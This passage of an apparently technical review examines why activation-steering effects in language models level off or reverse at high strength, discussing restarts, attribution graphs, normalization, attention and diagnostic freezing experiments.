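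It is harder to explain why the model stays on topic afterwards, when the vector is still present. Ordinary context could account for it, since on-topic text makes further on-topic text more likely. For 447 successful restarts, McKenzie and colleagues compared the text after the restart with steered continuations in two other conditions, scoring each for relevance:

| Condition | Average score |
|---|---|
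| Steered from the beginning | 8.7 |
| Steered after an on-topic passage of matching length | 30.4 |
| Steered, after the model's own restart | 54.5 |

An on-topic passage accounted for about half of the improvement. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that the rest could come from the wording of the correction, internal mechanisms that the correction activates, or both. Selection probably explains some of it too, because an answer entered this sample only if its restart had improved it, while the continuations after a matching passage were not filtered this way. The gap between 30.4 and 54.5 is therefore not a clean measure of active resistance.

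### Too rare to explain most reversals

Even if every successful restart removed the steered topic completely, the share of answers about that topic would fall by only 3.8 percentage points. The reduction would usually be smaller, because the off-topic first attempt remains in the answer and a keyword count would still include it. The reversals described earlier are far larger. Refusals in He and colleagues' experiments dropped from their peak to nearly zero, and the share of Qwen's answers containing philosophical words dropped from 51% to 1%. The models in those experiments have at most 4 billion parameters, and among the five models that McKenzie and colleagues tested, restarts were very rare in those with fewer than 70 billion.

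Successful restarts also become rarer above the threshold, so they can't keep reducing a steering effect as the coefficient grows. At most, they could cause a small dip in the effect just before the text becomes incoherent.

Restarts matter more when the model is instructed to make them. When McKenzie and colleagues added an instruction to stop and get back on track if the model noticed itself going off topic, successful restarts in Llama-3.3-70B rose from 3.8% to 14.8% of answers, a large enough share to be visible in an ordinary dose-response curve. A sweep that uses a system prompt about staying on topic could therefore show a weaker steering effect than the same sweep without one.

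These figures leave out answers that return to the question without an explicit restart. McKenzie and colleagues tried to count such answers with a more general judge, but it was unreliable. A human who had not seen the judge's ratings gave an average of 3.3 to answers it had rated at least 8 out of 10 for recovery. Some of these answers had never left the topic, and others were in another language. Silent recovery could be more common than explicit restarts, and its effect on steering curves is unknown.

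## Experiments that separate the mechanisms

Normalization, attention, later layers, the final softmax and feedback through generated text can all flatten or reverse a steering curve, and the curve alone rarely shows which one is responsible. A researcher can find out by holding one part of the network at its unsteered values, repeating the sweep, and checking whether the curve still flattens or reverses. No experiment described here does this for a whole curve, but several do part of it.

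### What an attribution graph holds fixed

Ameisen and colleagues build a separate "local replacement model" for each prompt and compute the attribution graph in it. They keep the original attention patterns and normalization denominators, and add constant error terms to make up for whatever the transcoder features fail to reproduce. On the unmodified prompt, this model gives exactly the same output as the real one, and its only remaining nonlinear steps are the features' activation thresholds.

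The result has been compared to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function near one point and becomes less accurate farther away. Steering at a high coefficient tests the approximation far from that point.

To check a graph, researchers change a feature in the real model using constrained patching. They choose a range of layers, calculate what the MLP outputs in that range would be with the feature's contribution changed, and fix the outputs at those values. Layers after the range respond normally, except that attention patterns stay at their unsteered values in every layer. Fixing the outputs prevents double counting, because a cross-layer feature writes to many layers, and what it writes at layer 2 may already cause part of what it would write at layer 3.

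In constrained patching with attention frozen, changing feature A almost inevitably changes feature B as the direct edge from A to B predicts, because the edge describes a linear effect that the intervention nearly reproduces by construction. A more informative test is whether the change in B then affects a third feature and the output as the graph predicts.

The choice of layers to patch can also change the measured effect of steering. In one example, the model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The "Analytics" feature acts mostly through features in layer 13 and beyond that prepare the acronym. Ameisen and colleagues expected suppressing the "Analytics" feature to have less effect as they extended the patched range past layer 13, because patching would hold those later features fixed. This decline would occur even if nothing in the model counteracted the suppression.

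### How well the predictions hold

Ameisen and colleagues compared whole internal states in addition to ranking the effects of single features. They made the same change in the local replacement model and in an 18-layer research model, then measured how each model's activations shifted. One layer after the change, the two shifts had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalized mean squared error of about 0.4. The disagreement grew over later layers, and the sizes of the shifts diverged much more than their directions.

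They suspect that the frozen normalization denominators cause the errors in size. This is plausible because real normalization would shrink the effect of a change that lengthens the residual stream. But these errors were greater with larger sets of transcoder features, even though the denominators were frozen in every case, so the transcoders probably contribute too. Freezing the denominators in the real model as well would show how much of the error comes from each.

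Attention can't explain any of this gap, because they froze its patterns in both models. Their graphs can therefore pass these tests and still miss an effect that depends on where the model attends. When they traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku answered a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph showed that the model copied the letter B from the correct option, but not how it identified that option.

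Some groups of features needed strong interventions before the output changed. In the acronym example, reversing the sign of the "say _A" group's activation had little effect, but multiplying it by −5 had a visible effect. This group has one feature, compared with six in the "say D_" group, and acts indirectly through another group. A large coefficient may therefore be needed because the steered feature carries only part of the concept, even if later layers don't counteract the steering.

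*circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) is open-source software for the same kind of experiment. By default it uses iterative patching, which recalculates the features inside the patched range and so captures how they affect one another. Ameisen and colleagues warn that errors can accumulate in this procedure because it repeatedly converts activations into features and back.

In one demonstration, Hanna and colleagues asked Gemma-2-2B for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They multiplied the "Texas" features by −4 and set the "California" features to ten times their original value, using constrained patching over layers 16 to 21. The most likely answer changed from Austin, at 44%, to Sacramento, at 30%. This is good evidence that the model uses an intermediate representation of the state, but the demonstration used only one strength for each group of features,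 so it doesn't show how the effect varies with strength.

### A graph edge that seems to fail

Steering the real model under two conditions is more informative than comparing it with its replacement model. At each coefficient, the researcher steers once with attention weights and normalization scales frozen at their unsteered values, and once with both free to change. The difference between the runs measures the combined effect of the changes in attention and normalization, including any response in later layers.

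Take an invented edge from a "Texas" feature at the word "Dallas" to a "say Austin" feature at the end of the prompt. An attention head carries the signal with a weight of 0.5, and the graph predicts that each unit added to the Texas feature raises the signal by 0.05. The stream at "Dallas" is 100 long and perpendicular to the added vector. As the dose grows, the token's key changes and the head attends to it less:

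| Amount added | Attention weight | Signal, both frozen | Signal, normalization free | Signal, both free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 20 | 0.50 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 50 | 0.45 | 3.5 | 3.1 | 2.8 |
| 100 | 0.30 | 6.0 | 4.2 | 2.5 |
| 200 | 0.10 | 11.0 | 4.9 | 1.0 |

The edge is accurate near the original prompt, where adding 20 raises the signal by almost exactly the predicted amount. A researcher who tested only an addition of 200 would see no effect and might wrongly reject the edge.

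The frozen and free signals differ by 10 at the highest dose, but the share attributed to each mechanism depends on which is freed first. Freeing normalization first removes 6.1, and freeing attention then removes 3.9. If attention is freed first, it removes 8.8 and normalization removes 1.2, assuming the attention weights would be the same. The split changes because each mechanism multiplies the signal, so the amount it removes depends on how much signal is left. Reporting the signal for all four combinations of frozen and free mechanisms avoids choosing an order arbitrarily.

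A failure at high dose is evidence against the edge if the response is also wrong at low doses, for example if it has the wrong sign or is far too small in both directions. It is also evidence against the edge if the response stays wrong after the researcher restores the attention weights and normalization scales used to compute the graph. In that case, the transcoder may have misrepresented the MLPs between the two features, or a feature missing from the graph may have switched on. The low-dose checks should measure the target feature's input before the threshold is applied, since an inactive feature can stay at zero even when its input rises as predicted.

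A graph used to explain why the model answered "Austin" only needs to be right at the Texas feature's actual strength. But if someone uses an edge in that graph to predict what happens at ten times that strength, the failure at 200 refutes the prediction.

### Restoring clean outputs

Vardhan and Teja (2026), in *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations*, disturbed the residual stream of the 24-layer Pythia-410M, then restored parts of the model to see how much of the damage disappeared. They changed either the stream's direction, by rotating it towards a random perpendicular direction, or its length, by randomly stretching or shrinking it, and moved it by the same distance in both cases. They made these changes at every token position in layers 8 to 15 and measured the increase in loss on 281 sentences from Wikipedia.

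They then saved outputs from an undisturbed run and inserted them into the disturbed one, first for attention and separately for LayerNorm. The distance moved was 5, in a stream typically 15 to 25 long:

| What changed | Increase in loss | Recovered with clean attention outputs | Recovered with clean LayerNorm outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction | 3.61 | 28.4% | 13.7% |
| Length | 0.68 | 15.2% | 29.9% |

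Vardhan and Teja conclude that changes in direction do much of their damage through attention, and changes in length through LayerNorm. Length can matter even though LayerNorm discards it, because later layers keep adding updates of roughly the usual size, so an error in length becomes an error in direction one layer later. For example, a perpendicular update of length 5 turns a stream of length 20 by 14°, but turns a stream that has shrunk to 15 by 18°.

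Restoring clean LayerNorm outputs gives attention and the MLP clean inputs, so both should produce clean outputs in the repaired layers. The LayerNorm repair should therefore include the attention repair, yet it recovered only half as much for changes in direction, so the percentages can't be read as shares of the damage. The MLPs may have been partly correcting the disturbance, as in self-repair, in which case restoring their original outputs removed that correction.

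The attention repair is also broader than freezing attention weights, because it restores each attention layer's complete output, including the content copied between positions. The 28.4% figure is therefore consistent with Cheng and colleagues' refusal experiment, where freezing the weights alone reduced the effect of steering only slightly.

The results depend on the model. In Pythia-1.4B, restoring clean attention outputs recovered 23.8% of the damage from changes in direction and 2.0% of the damage from changes in length. In OPT-1.3B, which also uses LayerNorm, it recovered more of the damage from changes in length (34.4%) than from changes in direction (27.0%). In TinyLlama-1.1B, which uses RMSNorm, small changes in length did about five times as much damage as equally large changes in direction, the opposite of the Pythia result.

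Even within Pythia-410M, which disturbance looks worse depends on the measure. At a distance of 5, changing the direction lowered accuracy on subject–verb agreement from 89.5% to 87.9%, while changing the length lowered it to 69.1%. All these disturbances were random, so the experiment is better evidence of how damage spreads through a model than of why a feature's target effect levels off.

The damage did level off. Changes in direction increased the loss by 3.76, 7.06, 7.72 and 7.75 at distances of 5, 10, 15 and 20. The undisturbed loss was 4.11, so the total reached almost 11.9, while guessing uniformly among about 50,000 tokens gives a loss of 10.8. The model was confidently wrong, which contradicts Vardhan and Teja's suggestion that it cannot do worse than random predictions. Bounded logits, which normalization guarantees, would explain the plateau better.

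### Rotating the stream without lengthening it

Adding a vector to the residual stream changes both the stream's direction and its length. In *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, Aparin and Gaintseva (2026) separated these two changes while steering towards truthfulness, positive sentiment and less toxic text. They used seven Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, and steered at every token position, three quarters of the way through each model.

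The first experiment tested whether information about a concept lies in an activation's direction or its length. Simple classifiers identified the concept about as well from the direction alone as from the complete activation, but did little better than chance from the length alone.

They then specified the cosine similarity that the steered stream should have with the concept direction, from 0.1 to 0.7. One method adds as much of the vector as each token needs to reach the target. Another rotates the stream to the same direction and keeps its length. Assuming that the stream starts perpendicular to the vector, and taking its original length as 1, the two methods compare as follows:

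| Target cosine | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative dose when adding | 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.98 |
| Stream length after adding | 1.01 | 1.05 | 1.15 | 1.40 |
| Original contents left after rotating | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.71 |

Rotation keeps the activation's length fixed and addition changes it, but the next normalization removes this difference, so the following layer receives the same input either way. At high targets, though, rotation made the steered model much worse at predicting ordinary text and lowered MMLU accuracy more than addition did. Keeping the length fixed therefore did not prevent strong steering from degrading the model.

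Aparin and Gaintseva tested the effect of length separately by rotating activations to a fixed direction and then multiplying them by 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 or 1.2. At a target of 0.7, raising the multiplier from 1.0 to 1.2 reduced perplexity (the exponential of the average loss) by a factor of about 1.8. Scores for the target behaviour stayed within about 2.5 percentage points. Over this range, the steering effect depended largely on direction, while length affected how well the model still worked.

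One proposed explanation is that a longer vector gives the token more capacity to represent both the concept and its context. A simpler one is that rotation at fixed length shrinks the original contents, to 71% at the highest target. Later layers still write updates of about the usual size, so the prompt's information makes up a smaller share of the residual stream with every layer. Multiplying the rotated vector by 1.2 restores the original contents to 86%, while addition leaves them at full length. No experiment has compared these two explanations.

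Aparin and Gaintseva also tested ordinary steering, with the same coefficient for every token, and a version that rescaled the stream to its original length afterwards. The two behaved very similarly at all strengths, which fits neither explanation well. It is unclear why length should matter so much more when each token gets its own coefficient.

Researchers could test whether normalization flattens a steering curve by rotating the stream instead of adding a vector. With addition, raising the relative dose from 2 to 4 turns the stream by only another 13°, so an effect that follows the angle seems to level off. Plotting the effect against the angle removes this compression. If the effect still levels off, something else must contribute. Aparin and Gaintseva's highest target corresponds to a relative dose of about 1, which is too low for this test. They also used only one layer per model and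 one random seed.

### Tests and what they would show

Each of these tests repeats a sweep with one change:

| Test | Result | Likely cause of the original bend |
|---|---|---|
| Plot against relative dose | Curves from different layers bend at similar relative doses | Normalization |
| Freeze normalization scales | The effect keeps growing where it had levelled off | Normalization |
| Freeze attention weights | The plateau or fall disappears | Attention that saturates or moves elsewhere |
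| Freeze later MLPs | The weak response at low doses becomes stronger | Correction by later layers |
| Freeze later MLPs | The fall at high doses disappears | Features that switch on and oppose the effect |
| Rotate instead of adding, and plot against angle | The effect keeps rising | Normalization |
| Steer one position, then all | The plateau appears only with one position | Attention that concentrates on the steered token |
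| Steer one position, then all | The collapse appears only with all positions | Disturbance that builds up across positions |
| Read log-odds instead of probabilities | The log-odds keep rising in a straight line | The final softmax |
| Use one forward pass on fixed text | The bend disappears | Feedback through generated text |

The last two tests are the easiest because they require no change to the network beyond the steering. They also show whether there is any leveling off or reversal inside the network to explain.

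Freezing the MLPs can weaken the steering effect itself, as well as remove the leveling off or reversal. When Cheng and colleagues subtracted the refusal vector from the MLPs' inputs, so that the MLPs no longer responded to it directly, steering lost 45% of its effect on average. This is because a frozen MLP stops passing the concept on to later layers as well as correcting for it. Researchers should therefore compare the shapes, as well as the heights, of the curves of effect against coefficient with and without freezing.

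The effects of separate interventions need not add up to 100%. In the refusal experiment, the average losses from freezing the attention weights, freezing the value vectors and changing the MLP inputs total 118%. The losses overlap because components that work in sequence carry some of the same signal.

Freezing one mechanism can also make the steering effect level off or reverse through another. With the normalization scales frozen, attention scores can grow without limit, so attention may saturate even if it never does in the intact model. Freezing the attention weights as well would rule this out.

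Freezing attention at only one steering strength cannot show why the effect levels off or reverses as strength increases. In the refusal experiment, freezing attention weights reduced steering performance by between 3% (Gemma 2 2B on harmless prompts) and 15% (Llama 3.2 3B on harmful ones), all at strengths that worked well. Luo and colleagues found that steering the queries more strongly moves more attention, so freezing attention could make little difference at a moderate coefficient but a large difference at coefficients where the text starts to fail.

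### A model without normalization

A steering sweep in a model without LayerNorm, such as the retrained GPT-2 Large that Shinkle and Heimersheim studied, would avoid some of these complications. Their experiment didn't perturb the residual stream very strongly, so it tested stable regions but not the limit that normalization imposes.

In a model without any normalization, cross-entropy should keep rising at large coefficients instead of levelling off. Steering every position in this model should also make most attention heads concentrate on a few tokens instead of spreading their attention out.

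If the target effect, measured in log-odds, levelled off at the same relative dose in a GPT-2 Large retrained without normalization as in the original, normalization would be an unlikely cause. If the plateau vanished, the result would be harder to interpret, because retraining also changes the other weights. A second test could freeze the normalization scales in the original model, which would leave those weights unchanged.
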